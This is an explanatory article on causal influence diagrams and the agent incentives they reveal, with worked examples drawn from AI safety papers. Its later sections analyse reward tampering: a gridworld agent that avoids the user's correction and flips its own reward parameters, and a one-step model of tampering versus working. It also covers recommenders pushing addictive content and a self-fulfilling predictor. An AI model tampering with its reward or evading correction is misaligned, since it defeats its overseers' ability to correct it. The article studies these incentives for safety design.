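# Agent incentives that a causal diagram allows but the specified AI model lacks: worked examples

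## What a causal influence diagram says about an agent's incentives

A causal influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem. Its nodes represent an agent's decisions, the outcomes its objective rewards, and other features of the situation. Its arrows show which of these may causally affect which. AI safety researchers use such diagrams to work out what an AI system has an incentive to do, often before it has been trained. For example, they might ask whether a recommender system could get more clicks by changing its users' opinions, or whether a program that predicts students' grades would do better by treating applicants of different races differently. "Incentive" is a technical term here that concerns the behaviour that scores best on the system's objective, in particular what that behaviour takes into account and what it influences to achieve its score.

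Decision analysts have used influence diagrams since the 1970s to help people make better decisions. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) instead puts a machine-learning system in the place of the decision-maker and uses the diagram to predict the system's behaviour. The paper also gives tests for four kinds of incentive. These tests use only the graph, so an analyst can apply them without knowing any probabilities or the exact form of the objective. However, many models can fit the same graph. An incentive that the graph allows, called a flagged incentive, is present in at least one of those models but may be absent from the model of the system at hand.

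### Nodes, arrows and policies

Everitt and colleagues use a content recommender as a running example, which can be drawn with three nodes. D is the recommender's choice of which posts to show, political or apolitical. O is the user's opinion, which the posts affect. U is the number of clicks, which depends on the user's opinion and also directly on the posts, since some posts get clicks whatever the user thinks. The diagram therefore has the arrows D → O, O → U and D → U.

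A causal influence diagram is a directed acyclic graph, so no path along its arrows leads back to its starting point. D is a decision node. U is a utility node, which represents a quantity the agent maximises. O is a structure node, the type used for everything else. Utility nodes have no outgoing arrows, and if a diagram has several, the agent maximises the expected value of their sum.

An arrow into O or U means that the variable at its head may depend directly on the variable at its tail, but need not. A missing arrow rules out direct dependence. Arrows into a decision node are information links, which show what the agent observes before it decides. The three-node recommender has no information links, so it chooses posts without observing anything first. In a larger version, Everitt and colleagues add the user's original opinion, B, and a model of that opinion, M, with arrows B → M and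 B → O. An information link M → D lets the recommender observe M but not B.

A policy is the agent's rule for turning its observations, and possibly some private randomness, into a decision. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected utility, and a problem may have several optimal policies. The four tests apply to diagrams with a single decision. These include diagrams of supervised learning, and of tasks with many steps if one treats the choice of the whole policy as the decision.

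The arrows in a causal influence diagram have to follow real causal directions. Everitt and colleagues give two diagrams that differ only in the direction of one arrow. Both imply the same probabilities under every policy, so correlations in data would not distinguish them, but only the causally correct diagram shows that a certain variable can influence an optimal decision.

### The specified model

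Calculating anything requires adding functions and probabilities to the graph. The result is a specified model, formally a structural causal influence model, with four parts, $\langle \mathcal{G}, \mathcal{E}, F, P \rangle$. $\mathcal{G}$ is the diagram. $\mathcal{E}$ is a set of background variables, one for each node, which stand for whatever the diagram leaves out. $F$ contains a function for every node except the decision, and $P$ is a probability distribution under which the background variables are independent of one another. In the recommender, $O = f_O(D, \mathcal{E}_O)$ and $U = f_U(D, O, \mathcal{E}_U)$. $D$ has no function until someone supplies a policy, and the model then determines the probability of every outcome. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) extends this format with explicit constraints on decisions and with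 inputs that have no fixed distribution.

All randomness sits in the background variables, and each function is deterministic. The functions are needed because tables of conditional probabilities cannot answer some questions about what would have happened under different conditions. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, illustrates this with a sprinkler and a lawn, an example repeated here with slightly altered numbers. In one model, 90% of lawns are healthy exactly when the sprinkler is on, and the other 10% exactly when it is off. In another model, 80% of lawns are healthy exactly when the sprinkler is on, 10% are always healthy and 10% are always unhealthy. Both models give a healthy lawn with probability 0.9 if someone turns the sprinkler on and 0.1 if someone turns it off. But they differ on whether a lawn that is healthy with the sprinkler on would also have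 been healthy with it off. In the first model it certainly would not have been, while in the second it would have been with probability 0.1/0.9, or one in nine. No experiment on the sprinkler can distinguish the two models, so the answer has to come from the functions.

An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves every other function unchanged. Intervening on the user's opinion changes the clicks but not the posts, because influence runs only forward along arrows. A subscript marks a variable's value under an intervention, so $O_d$ is the opinion the user would have if the recommender showed posts d.

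A nested counterfactual passes the effect of a decision through only one chosen variable. For the recommender it is $U_{O_d}$. To compute it, we fix the background variables, work out the opinion $O_d$ that posts d would have produced, and put that opinion into the function for clicks, while D keeps the value that the policy gave it. The result is the number of clicks that the posts actually shown would get from a user whose opinion had been formed by posts d.

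Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, explain the same idea with a lecturer who decides whether to put a lecture online. Going online lowers attendance and affects test scores directly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 students attend if the lecture stays offline and 50 if it goes online. Suppose also that the average score is half the attendance, plus 10 points if students can watch online. The score is then 40 offline and 25 + 10 = 35 online, so the lecturer does best to stay offline. The nested counterfactual keeps the lecture offline but gives attendance the value it would have had online, which makes the score 25. The 15-point drop from 40 is the part of the effect that passes through attendance.

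### d-separation

Some of the graphical tests depend on whether one variable can carry information about another once certain variables are known. The standard tool for this is d-separation, which checks whether a set Z of known variables blocks every path between two nodes. A path may follow arrows in either direction.

- On a chain A → W → C or a fork A ← W → C, Z blocks the path if it contains W. A weather forecast and the state of a lawn both depend on the weather, and the forecast carries no further news about the lawn to someone who already knows the weather.
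- On a collider A → W ← C, Z blocks the path unless it contains W or a descendant of W. A reader's interest in a topic and the quality of a headline may be unrelated, but once it is known that the reader clicked, a dull headline is evidence of interest.

A path is also blocked if one of its endpoints is in Z. If Z blocks every path between X and Y, it d-separates them, and X and Y are independent given Z in every model that fits the graph. If some path remains open, X and Y are d-connected, and they are dependent given Z in at least one model that fits the graph. Carey cites a stronger result, that they are dependent in almost all such models.

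### Four kinds of incentive

A variable X has value of information if observing X before deciding lets the agent reach a higher expected utility. Carey gives the example of a game that pays 1 for correctly guessing how a fair coin has landed and 0 for a wrong guess. Seeing the coin before guessing raises the player's best expected payoff from 0.5 to 1, so the value of information is 0.5.

The graphical test starts by adding an information link from X to D if the diagram lacks one. The diagram admits value of information for X if X is d-connected to a utility node downstream of D, given D and the agent's other observations. An observation that meets this condition is called requisite, and the diagram does not rule out that it is useful. The test does not apply to variables downstream of D, because the added link would create a cycle.

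Everitt, Fox and colleagues, in a post for the Causal Incentives Working Group, describe Mr Jones, who decides whether to water his lawn after seeing a weather forecast and whether the newspaper has arrived. The forecast is requisite because Mr Jones does not observe the weather, which leaves the path forecast ← weather → grass open. No open path leads from the newspaper to the grass, so the newspaper is not requisite. In the larger recommender, M is requisite because the path M ← B → O → U is open.

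Two of the other tests need the minimal reduction, a version of the diagram without the information links from nonrequisite observations. Everitt and colleagues proved that every single-decision model has an optimal policy that uses only requisite observations, so removing these links doesn't reduce how well the agent can do. Mr Jones, for example, can do as well as possible without reading the newspaper.

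X has **value of control** if the agent could reach a higher expected utility by choosing the function for X as well as its own policy. In the coin game this value is again 0.5, because a player who controls the coin can make it land heads every time and guess heads. The diagram admits value of control if the minimal reduction contains a directed path (one that follows the arrows) from X to a utility node.

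The definition of value of control ignores what the agent can do. Mr Jones would gain from controlling the weather. As Carey and colleagues point out, a chess program would gain from its opponent's immediate resignation even if it had no way to bring that about. In the larger recommender, every node apart from the decision has value of control, including the user's original opinion, which formed before the recommender showed anything. Value of control therefore overstates the incentives that shape what an agent does, which is why a narrower concept, the instrumental control incentive, was defined.

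X has a **response incentive** if every optimal policy responds to X. A policy responds to X if some intervention on X would change the decision for at least one setting of the background variables, that is, if $D_x(\varepsilon) \neq D(\varepsilon)$ for some x and some ε. The intervention comes after the policy is in place, so the agent cannot choose a new policy in reply. The diagram admits a response incentive on X if the minimal reduction contains a directed path from X to D.

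Mr Jones's decision can respond to the forecast, and through it to the weather, but it cannot respond to the groundwater level, which he never learns about. Whether a response incentive is desirable depends on the variable. For example, designers may want a system to respond to its shutdown button but not to an applicant's gender.

**Instrumental control incentive.** X has an instrumental control incentive if the agent's decision makes a difference to expected utility by way of X. The definition uses the nested counterfactual. Write pa for the decision context, which is the set of values the agent has observed. In that context there is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy π* and some alternative decision d,

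$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid \mathrm{pa}] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid \mathrm{pa}].$$

The lecturer satisfies this, and so has an instrumental control incentive on attendance. Staying offline is the only optimal policy, and the expected score would be 25 instead of 40 if attendance took its online value. The post about Mr Jones by Everitt and colleagues offers a more intuitive reading, in which the agent has two copies of its decision, one that affects the world only through X and another that affects it in all other ways. The incentive exists if the copy that acts through X affects utility.

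The diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on X if a directed path from D to a utility node passes through X or ends at it. The diagram does not need to be trimmed first, because a path that starts at D cannot return to D in an acyclic graph and so never uses an information link. In the three-node recommender, the user's opinion O meets this condition because it lies on the path D → O → U. The clicks U also meet it, trivially, because they are the objective. In the larger version, B and M do not meet it, because no directed path leads from D to either of them.

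The inequality holds whether the alternative decision, through its influence on X, would have raised or lowered utility. An optimal policy may drastically change a variable as a side effect, but if that variable has no path to utility, the agent has no instrumental control incentive on it.

| Incentive on X | What must hold in the specified model | Graphical test |
|---|---|---|
| Value of information | The best attainable expected utility is higher with X observed than without | With the link X → D added, X is d-connected to a utility node downstream of D, given D and the other observations |
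| Value of control | The best attainable expected utility rises if the agent also chooses the function for X | Directed path from X to utility in the minimal reduction |
| Response incentive | Under every optimal policy, some intervention on X changes the decision | Directed path from X to D in the minimal reduction |
| Instrumental control incentive | In a given decision context and under every optimal policy, expected utility changes if X takes the value another decision would have given it | Directed path from D through X to utility |

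A response incentive or an instrumental control incentive is present only if every optimal policy meets the relevant condition. If several policies tie for best and one of them does not meet the condition, the incentive is absent, even if training happens to produce a policy that does. These incentives therefore describe what optimal behaviour requires, not everything it may include.

Everitt and colleagues define the instrumental control incentive for a particular decision context. The three-node recommender observes nothing, so its only context is the empty one. A recommender that observes M has a context for each value of M, and it may have an incentive to influence the opinions of one sort of user but not another. The earlier formulation by Carey and colleagues was looser because it required only that, for every optimal policy, some alternative decision make a difference in some context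 with positive probability. Two tied policies could therefore meet the condition in different contexts, whereas the 2021 version requires the same context for every optimal policy. A diagram admits the incentive if some model that fits it has the incentive in some context.

None of the graphical tests measures how strong an incentive is. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and add that causal relationships that change with circumstances are hard to express in causal diagrams.

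### Context-specific independence

An arrow may be active in some circumstances and idle in others, and the graph looks the same either way. Boutilier, Friedman and colleagues (1996), in *Context-Specific Independence in Bayesian Networks*, gave a formal account of this. Two variables X and Y are independent in the context C = c, given Z, if

$$P(x \mid y, z, c) = P(x \mid z, c) \quad \text{whenever } P(y, z, c) > 0.$$

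Ordinary conditional independence would require the equation to hold for every value of C. Context-specific independence requires it only for the value c.

For example, a lawn's health depends on rain and a sprinkler, so the diagram has an arrow from each to the lawn's health. The table gives the probability that the lawn is healthy.

| | Sprinkler off | Sprinkler on |
|---|---|---|
| No rain | 0.2 | 0.9 |
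| Rain | 0.9 | 0.9 |

On dry days the sprinkler raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.9. When it rains, the probability is 0.9 whether or not the sprinkler is on, so the arrow from the sprinkler to the lawn is inactive in that context. The diagram must still include the arrow because of the dry days. Because d-separation uses only the arrows, it cannot be used to show that this one is inactive when it rains.

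When a variable stops depending on some of its parents in a particular context, it can also become independent of more distant variables. In an example from *Hybrid Probabilistic Logic Programming* (2023), a variable E has the parents A, B and C, but does not depend on B or C when A = 1. Without the arrows from B and C, E is also independent of a more distant variable, given one further variable, although the full graph does not imply this. Boutilier and colleagues devised a technique based on d-separation for finding such independencies across a whole network.

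In a specified model, a stricter version of the same condition applies to the functions. The arrow from the sprinkler is inactive on rainy days in this stricter sense if the function for the lawn returns the same value whether the sprinkler is on or off, for every setting of the background variables. Equal probabilities do not guarantee this. Nine lawns in ten may be healthy on a rainy day either way, but they may not be the same nine, because the sprinkler could drown one lawn and rescue another.

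## How a specified model can lack an incentive that its diagram allows

A specified model can lack an incentive that its diagram allows because its functions leave an arrow unused, or because they use every arrow but still give the agent nothing to gain or lose through the variable of interest. The instrumental control incentive is the simplest example, because its graphical test requires only a directed path from the decision D through a variable X to a utility node.

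### Soundness and completeness

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt et al.) proves that this test is sound and complete. Soundness means that if the diagram has no such path, no model that fits the diagram has an instrumental control incentive on X. Completeness means that if the diagram has such a path, at least one model that fits it has the incentive, so no test that uses only the diagram could correctly rule out more cases.

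To prove soundness, suppose no directed path runs from D through X to a utility node. Then either no directed path runs from D to X, or none runs from X to a utility node. In the first case, the decision cannot affect X, so $X_d$ equals X for every decision d. In the second, changing X does not change utility. In both cases, $U_{X_d}(\varepsilon) = U(\varepsilon)$ for every setting ε of the background variables, so the two expectations are equal under every policy, whatever functions and probabilities the model contains.

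To prove completeness, Everitt and colleagues take any diagram with a path from D through X to U and construct a model in which the decision D is 0 or 1, each later variable on the path copies the one before it, and every variable off the path is 0. Total utility therefore equals D, and the only optimal policy chooses 1 whatever the agent observes. If X instead took the value it would have had under D = 0, the rest of the path would copy that 0 and utility would be 0 instead of 1, so the model has the incentive.

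Applied to the three-node recommender, this construction makes the user's opinion an exact copy of the posts and the number of clicks an exact copy of the opinion. The direct arrow from posts to clicks has no effect. The proof requires only that the functions fit the graph, not that real users behave this way, so nothing about any particular recommender follows from it. The construction can even produce a model that lacks an incentive its diagram allows. In a diagram with two routes, D → X → U and D → Y → U, the model used to prove that an incentive on X is possible holds Y at 0. The agent in that model has no incentive on Y, although the test flags both variables.

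*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) states that a diagram can only "assert the absence of instrumental goals, and never their presence", because a variable's probabilities need not depend on every one of its parents. An agent has an instrumental goal in this sense when it can cause an event that in turn raises its reward. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) likewise lists overestimating incentives as one limitation of its graphical tests. Carey adds that nobody has yet established how often models have the incentives their graphs permit.

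Discussions of examples sometimes drop the distinction between an incentive that the diagram allows and one that the specified model has. After applying the test to the recommender, *Agent Incentives* describes the user's opinion as a variable that "has an instrumental control incentive". The theorem supports only the weaker claim that some recommender with this diagram has one.

### Testing a specified model

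To find out whether a particular model has an instrumental control incentive on X, one can apply the definition directly:

1. Write down the function for every node except the decision, and the probabilities of the background variables.
2. Find all optimal policies. For each context that can occur, list the decisions with the highest expected utility. An optimal policy may choose any of these decisions, or randomise among them.
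3. For each optimal policy, each context and each alternative decision d, compute the nested counterfactual $U_{X_d}$, in which d acts only through X.
4. Compare the expected value of $U_{X_d}$ with the policy's ordinary expected utility in the same context. The incentive is present in that context if, under every optimal policy, at least one alternative decision makes a difference. The alternative may vary from one policy to another.

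The incentive is absent in a context if, under at least one optimal policy, no alternative decision makes a difference. The model lacks the incentive altogether if every context has such a policy.

The simplest diagram to try is D → X → U, where D is 0 or 1 and the agent observes nothing before choosing. Suppose X = D and U = X. The only optimal policy chooses D = 1, which yields a utility of 1. If X instead took the value it would have under D = 0, utility would be 0, so the incentive is present.

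In this diagram the whole effect of the decision passes through X, so $U_{X_d}$ is the utility that decision d would have produced. The incentive is therefore absent if all decisions have the same expected utility, and present otherwise. The table applies this test to five sets of functions.

| Functions | Expected utility of D = 0 | Expected utility of D = 1 | Incentive on X |
|---|---|---|---|
| X = D; U = X | 0 | 1 | Present |
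| X = D; U = 1 | 1 | 1 | Absent |
| X is a fair coin toss, 0 or 1; U = X | 0.5 | 0.5 | Absent |
| X = D; U is 1 if X = 0, and 0 or 2 at equal odds if X = 1 | 1 | 1 | Absent |
| X = D; two utilities, X and 1 − X | 1 | 1 | Absent |

### Idle arrows

If U is always 1, utility doesn't depend on X, even though the diagram has an arrow from X to U. If X is a coin toss, it doesn't depend on the decision, despite the arrow from the decision to X. Both models look artificial because the agent has no reason to prefer one decision to the other.

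A direct arrow D → U gives a more realistic case. Let X = D and U = 3D. The only optimal policy is D = 1, with a utility of 3. If X were 0 while the decision remained 1, utility would still be 3, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive on X. It still changes X from 0 to 1 as a side effect. Carey describes how this could happen with a recommender if users prefer to click on persuasive videos even before those videos have changed their preferences. He defines a separate concept, the impact incentive, for such side effects.

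A function can also depend on X in general, but not over the values that the agent can bring about. For example, in the diagram without the direct arrow, U might be 1 when X is above 5 and 0 otherwise. If the agent's decisions can only set X to 10 or 11, the incentive is absent. Adding a decision that lowers X to 4 creates the incentive, even though no optimal policy would make that decision, because the definition counts possible losses as well as gains.

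### Changes in spread and statistical dependence

In the fourth row of the table, the utility U depends on X so strongly that anyone who sees U can work out X. U is 1 when X is 0, and either 0 or 2 when X is 1. But X changes only the spread of U and leaves its average at 1.

The nested counterfactual differs from the actual utility in individual cases. Suppose the agent chooses D = 1. When the draw gives a utility of 2, changing X to 0 would lower the agent's utility by 1, and when the draw gives 0, the same change would raise it by 1. These differences cancel in the expected utility, which is all the agent maximises. If the designer rewarded the square root of U instead, D = 0 would still yield 1, but D = 1 would yield an average of about 0.71, so the incentive on X would be present.

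Statistical dependence on X is therefore not enough for an incentive. The same problem arises in proofs about value of information. Everitt and colleagues (2019) explain that they could not base their completeness proof on the known link between d-connection and dependence, because they needed to show a difference in expected utility. *Agent Incentives* identifies this gap in an earlier attempted proof by Nielsen and Jensen (1999), who inferred from the fact that utility is a function of X that a decision requires X.

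For observations, even a difference in expected utility may not be enough. Suppose a fair coin S comes up −1 or 1, and the agent then chooses D to be −1 or 1.

- If U = D + S, utility is 2 higher when S is 1 than when it is −1. But D = 1 is the best choice in both cases, so seeing the coin first is worth nothing.
- If U = D × S, an agent that sees the coin can match it and earn 1 every time, while an agent that does not see it earns 0 on average.

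The completeness proofs for value of information use products like the second one, because the observation has to change which decision is best.

### Utilities that cancel

In the last row of the table, X raises one utility by exactly as much as it lowers the other. The definition of the incentive uses total utility, which stays at 1.

Each of the two utility nodes still has its own instrumental control incentive. When D = 1, the utilities are 1 and 0, and the total would fall to 0 if only the first utility took the value it has under D = 0. When D = 0, the utilities are 0 and 1, and the total would rise to 2 if only the first utility took the value it has under D = 1. A change in either utility alone would therefore affect the agent, but X always changes both.

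The incentive is absent only if the cancellation is exact. If the second utility were 1 − 0.9X, choosing D = 1 would give a total utility of 1.1 instead of 1, and the incentive would be present. So if the weights are only estimates, the incentive may be present even when the estimates cancel exactly.

### Ties between optimal policies

A tie for the best decision does not always remove an incentive. If three decisions in the diagram D → X → U yield utilities of 1, 1 and 0, the incentive on X is present because the third decision yields less than the other two. When some decisions do worse than others, a tie removes the incentive only if one of the tied policies reaches the same utility without relying on X.

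An example from *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) can be extended to show this. A recommender knows whether a user prefers comedy or drama, each with probability 0.5. It can show comedy, drama or addictive content. The user watches anything that is addictive or matches their preference, and the recommender earns 1 if the user watches and 0 otherwise. Matching the preference, showing addictive content and mixing the two therefore all earn 1.

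The recommender has an instrumental control incentive on whether the user watches. A user who prefers comedy would not watch a drama, so utility would fall from 1 to 0 if watching took the value it would have had under a drama recommendation. This is true under every optimal policy.

Now add a variable A for the user's craving, which is 1 after addictive content and 0 otherwise. Let the user watch if the content matches their preference or if A = 1. A lies on a directed path from the decision to utility, so the graphical test flags it. The two policies give different results:

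- If the recommender shows addictive content, A is 1 and utility is 1. With A at 0, the user would have neither a craving nor matching content and would stop watching, so utility would fall to 0.
- If the recommender matches the preference, the user watches whether A is 0 or 1, so utility stays at 1.

Because one optimal policy does not rely on A, the incentive on A is absent.

Breaking the tie can create the incentive. If the recommender received an extra 0.1 whenever a user with a craving watched, showing addictive content would be the only optimal policy and the incentive on A would be present. Deducting 0.1 in the same circumstances would make matching the only optimal policy, but there would still be an incentive on A, because utility would fall from 1 to 0.9 if A took the value it has under addictive content. Carey makes the more general point that penalties for changing a variable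 give the agent an instrumental control incentive to keep it near its baseline. Deducting 0.1 for choosing addictive content, whether or not the user had a craving, would break the tie in favour of matching without creating an incentive on A.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* uses its version of the example to define intention, which concerns the reasons for choosing a particular policy. A recommender that shows addictive content intends the user to watch, because other policies would do just as well if the user were certain to watch anyway. An intention can therefore be present under just one of several tied policies, whereas an instrumental control incentive must hold under all of them. The same graphical test is sound and complete for both concepts, so a diagram can also allow an intention that the specified model lacks.

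### Arrows that are inactive in the relevant context

*The Reasons that Agents Act* also considers a user who sometimes falls asleep with the app running, which counts as watching. If the recommender knows that the user is asleep, it is in a third context, in which the user "watches" whatever it shows. The arrow from the decision to watching is inactive there, so the recommender has no instrumental control incentive on watching, although it still has one in the contexts where the user is awake.

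The arrow into utility can be inactive instead. Carey describes a combination lock that opens only if both digits are 9. If the first digit is 9, an agent setting the second has an incentive to control it, because any value other than 9 would leave the lock closed. If the first digit is 8, the lock stays closed whatever the second digit is. So in a model where the first digit is always 8, the agent has no incentive to control the second digit in any context, even though the function for the lock is unchanged.

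Two arrows on a path may also be active only at different times, so the agent can never affect its utility along the whole path. Everitt and colleagues (2019) apply this idea to a question-answering system rewarded for correct predictions. People who read a prediction may act on it and change what happens. The diagram therefore has a path from the answer through the state of the world to the reward, as well as a direct arrow from the answer to the reward.

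Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has a 10% chance of going bankrupt, but that publishing a prediction of bankruptcy makes bankruptcy certain. The system gets a utility of 1 for a correct prediction and −1 for an incorrect one. Predicting survival has an expected utility of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, while predicting bankruptcy has an expected utility of 1, so predicting bankruptcy is the only optimal policy. If the company's fate were instead what it would have been after a prediction of survival, predicting bankruptcy would be correct only 10% of the time, and its expected utility would be 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. The system therefore has an instrumental control incentive on the company's fate.

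Stuart Armstrong's proposal for a counterfactual oracle, which Everitt and colleagues analyse, removes this incentive with a coin toss:

- After heads, people read the answer, but the system earns 0 whether or not it is correct. The arrow from the world to the reward is inactive.
- After tails, nobody reads the answer, and the system earns 1 or −1 as before. The arrow from the answer to the world is inactive.

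A single diagram that covers both outcomes of the toss still contains the path from the answer through the world to the reward. But if the coin is fair and the system does not see the result, predicting survival is the only optimal policy, with an expected utility of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. If the system still predicted survival but the company met the fate that a prediction of bankruptcy would have caused, the expected utility would not change, because the reward after heads is always 0 and nobody reads the answer after tails. The incentive is absent because this nested counterfactual is also 0.4.

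The incentive would return if, after tails, there were a 10% chance that the answer became public anyway. The expected utility of predicting survival would then fall from 0.4 to 0.31 if the company's fate were the one that a prediction of bankruptcy would have produced. This drop means the incentive is present, but predicting survival is still the best policy. Predicting bankruptcy would be better only if the chance of a leak exceeded 8/9.

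## Tampering with a reward function in the rocks-and-diamonds gridworld

A reinforcement-learning agent tries to maximise the sum of its rewards, the numbers a reward function returns at each time step. The reward function is typically a program on a nearby computer. If the agent's actions can affect that computer, changing the program may earn more reward than doing the task. In their paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues distinguish the implemented reward function, which is the program that actually runs, from the intended reward function, which would encourage the task the designers have in mind. In one of their hypothetical examples, an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer works out how to write its own update, and from then on it always receives the maximum reward.

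Designers rely on certain conditions to make the implemented reward function match the intended one, or come to match it. For example, the agent must not edit the function's program or interfere with the feedback people give to correct it. An agent tampers with its reward function when it influences the function by breaking such a condition. Reward tampering also includes falsifying the reward function's inputs, a separate problem with its own remedies.

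### The gridworld

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds by walking into them. The designers want diamonds, and no rocks, in a goal area. Two parameters, $\theta^{\text{diamond}}$ and $\theta^{\text{rock}}$, make up the implemented reward function. The reward at time t is

$$R_t = \theta^{\text{diamond}}_t \times (\text{diamonds in goal area}) + \theta^{\text{rock}}_t \times (\text{rocks in goal area}).$$

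Each parameter is either −1 or +1. The intended values are +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks, but the implemented function starts with the opposite values, so it initially rewards rocks and penalises diamonds.

Three squares on the grid can change the parameters, and the agent can walk over all of them. Each parameter has a tile that switches it between −1 and +1 when the agent steps on it. The third square holds a user, who sets both parameters to their intended values when the agent visits. The diamond parameter therefore follows the rule

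$$\theta^{\text{diamond}}_{t+1} = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if the agent moves to the user} \\ -\theta^{\text{diamond}}_t & \text{if it moves onto the diamond tile} \\ \theta^{\text{diamond}}_t & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The rule for the rock parameter is the same, except that the user sets it to −1 and the rock tile switches it.

The grid contains one diamond and two rocks. The table shows which objects the agent would do best to collect under each setting of the parameters, assuming all three fit in the goal area. The observed reward is what the agent receives, and the intended reward is what the intended function would have given for the same objects.

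| Parameters | Best objects to collect | Observed reward per step | Intended reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocks +1, diamonds −1 (at the start) | Two rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Rocks −1, diamonds +1 (after visiting the user) | One diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Both +1 | Two rocks and one diamond | 3 | −1 |
| Both −1 | None | 0 | 0 |

The designers rely on the agent not walking around the user and not stepping on the parameter tiles. The agent can earn more reward by doing either. If it avoids the user and leaves the tiles alone, it can earn 2 per step from the rocks, compared with 1 from the diamond after a correction. Avoiding the user counts as tampering even though the parameters don't change, because it prevents a correction that the designers expected.

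A standard agent chooses the policy with the highest expected sum of observed rewards. According to Everitt and colleagues, the optimal standard agent in this gridworld sets both parameters to 1 and then collects both rocks and diamonds. It could set them by walking around the user and stepping once on the diamond tile, or by visiting the user first and then stepping once on the rock tile. Visiting the user after that would undo the tampering, because the user always sets the parameters to the same values.

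Everitt and colleagues point out that reward function tampering can be identified only after someone specifies which part of the environment is the reward function and what the agent is expected not to do to it. The rules of movement don't include this information. If the parameters were ordinary features of the grid, stepping on a tile would be a legitimate way to score, like flipping a switch in a video game.

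### The path that the diagram flags

The causal influence diagram for this problem has a state $S_t$, parameters $\Theta_t$ and a reward $R_t$ at each time step, and an action $A_t$ at each step except the last. The next state depends on the current state and action. The next parameters depend on the current parameters, the state, the action and the intended reward function. Each reward depends on the state and the parameters at the same time step.

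With three time steps, the routes from the first action to a reward through $\Theta_2$ include:

- $A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2$
- $A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to \Theta_3 \to R_3$

The designers would prefer the agent to earn its reward by changing the state instead, for example along the path $A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2$. Everitt and colleagues note that the user cares about what is in the goal area and rarely about the parameters. The graphical test still flags $\Theta_2$ because it lies on a directed path from an action to a reward.

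The gridworld involves many actions, but one can still apply the single-decision definition by treating the whole policy as the decision. Everitt, Fox and colleagues note in *Incentives from a causal perspective* that this no longer shows which action an incentive belongs to. The alternative is to study one action while holding the policies for all the others fixed, which is not always realistic because policies adapt.

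If we treat the policy as the decision, the gridworld has the incentive its diagram allows, an instrumental control incentive on the parameters. Under the optimal policy, both parameters are 1 and the three objects give a reward of 3 per step. If the parameters instead had the values they would take under a policy of visiting the user and leaving the tiles alone, the same three objects would give a reward of 1 − 2 = −1 per step.

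### A one-step version

Everitt and colleagues claim only that a standard agent "may" have an instrumental goal to tamper. The one exception they give is a reward function that already assigns maximal reward to every state. A smaller model with invented numbers helps show what is missing in that case.

The agent makes one decision, D, whether to work or tamper. Working finishes the task and leaves the original reward function in place. Tampering leaves the task undone and installs a replacement function. S records whether the task is done, and Θ records which function is running. The utility U is the reward that Θ assigns to S. The diagram has two paths from the decision to utility, D → S → U and D → Θ → U, so the test flags the reward function regardless of the rewards the replacement assigns.

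The original function pays 1 if the task is done and 0 if it is not. Working therefore always earns 1. The reward for tampering depends on the replacement:

| Replacement pays | Utility of working | Utility of tampering | Optimal decision | Utility if only the reward function changed | Control incentive on the reward function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 always | 1 | 2 | Tamper | 0 | Present |
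| 1 always | 1 | 1 | Either | 1 when working, 0 when tampering | Absent |
| 0.5 always | 1 | 0.5 | Work | 0.5 | Present |
| 2 only if the task is done | 1 | 0 | Work | 2 | Present |

The fifth column gives the nested counterfactual, which keeps the optimal decision and its effect on the task but gives the reward function the value that the other decision would have produced. The agent cannot produce this combination by itself, because it can only finish the task and keep the original function, or leave the task unfinished and get the replacement.

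If tampering makes the reward function always return 2, the agent tampers and earns 2 without doing the task. Under the original function, it would earn 0 for leaving the task undone, so the incentive is present.

If the replacement reward function always gives 1, working and tampering are both optimal. An agent that works gets 1 under either function, so changing the function makes no difference, whereas an agent that tampers would get 0 under the original. The incentive is absent because it fails under one of the optimal policies, although training could still produce an agent that tampers.

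If the replacement reward function always gives 0.5, the agent does the task and receives 1. If someone installed the replacement after the agent had finished, the agent would receive only 0.5. The incentive is present because the definition requires only that utility would differ, whether through a gain or a loss. In this model the difference is a loss, so the incentive is to leave the reward function alone.

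Suppose the replacement reward function gives 2 only if the task is done. The agent has an incentive to get this function, since a finished task would then earn 2 instead of 1. But tampering means giving up the task, which would earn 0, so the agent again works and earns 1.

Of these four replacements, only the one that creates a tie removes the incentive. In general, though, a tie is neither necessary nor sufficient to remove it. Suppose a replacement gives a reward of a for a finished task and b for an unfinished one. If b is greater than 1, the agent tampers and would receive 0 under the original function, so the incentive is present. If b is less than 1, the agent works, and the incentive is present unless a is 1. If b equals 1, the decisions tie, and the incentive is present under both unless a is 1. The incentive is therefore absent exactly when a = 1 and b ≤ 1.

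For example, a replacement function that gives a reward of 1 for a finished task and 0.5 for an unfinished one removes the incentive to tamper without a tie. The agent works because tampering would yield only 0.5, and once the task is done, the original and replacement functions give the same reward.

### Goals, incentives and behaviour

The one-step model separates three questions: whether the agent has a goal to tamper, whether it has a control incentive on its reward function, and whether it tampers.

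An instrumental goal requires the observed reward to rise, whereas a control incentive requires only that utility would change.

When the replacement reward function always gives a reward of 2, the agent has a control incentive and a goal to tamper, and it tampers. When the replacement always gives 0.5, the agent still has a control incentive, but it has no goal to tamper and doesn't tamper, because installing the replacement can only lower the reward for finished work.

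The replacement that pays 2 only for a finished task is harder to classify. The new function alone would raise a working agent's reward from 1 to 2, which fits the definition of an instrumental goal. But the agent can install it only by leaving the task undone, so tampering lowers its reward from 1 to 0 overall. Whether the agent has a goal to tamper depends on which effect one counts, but it does not tamper in either case. If a later version of the system could both finish the task and install the replacement, it would earn 2 by doing so.

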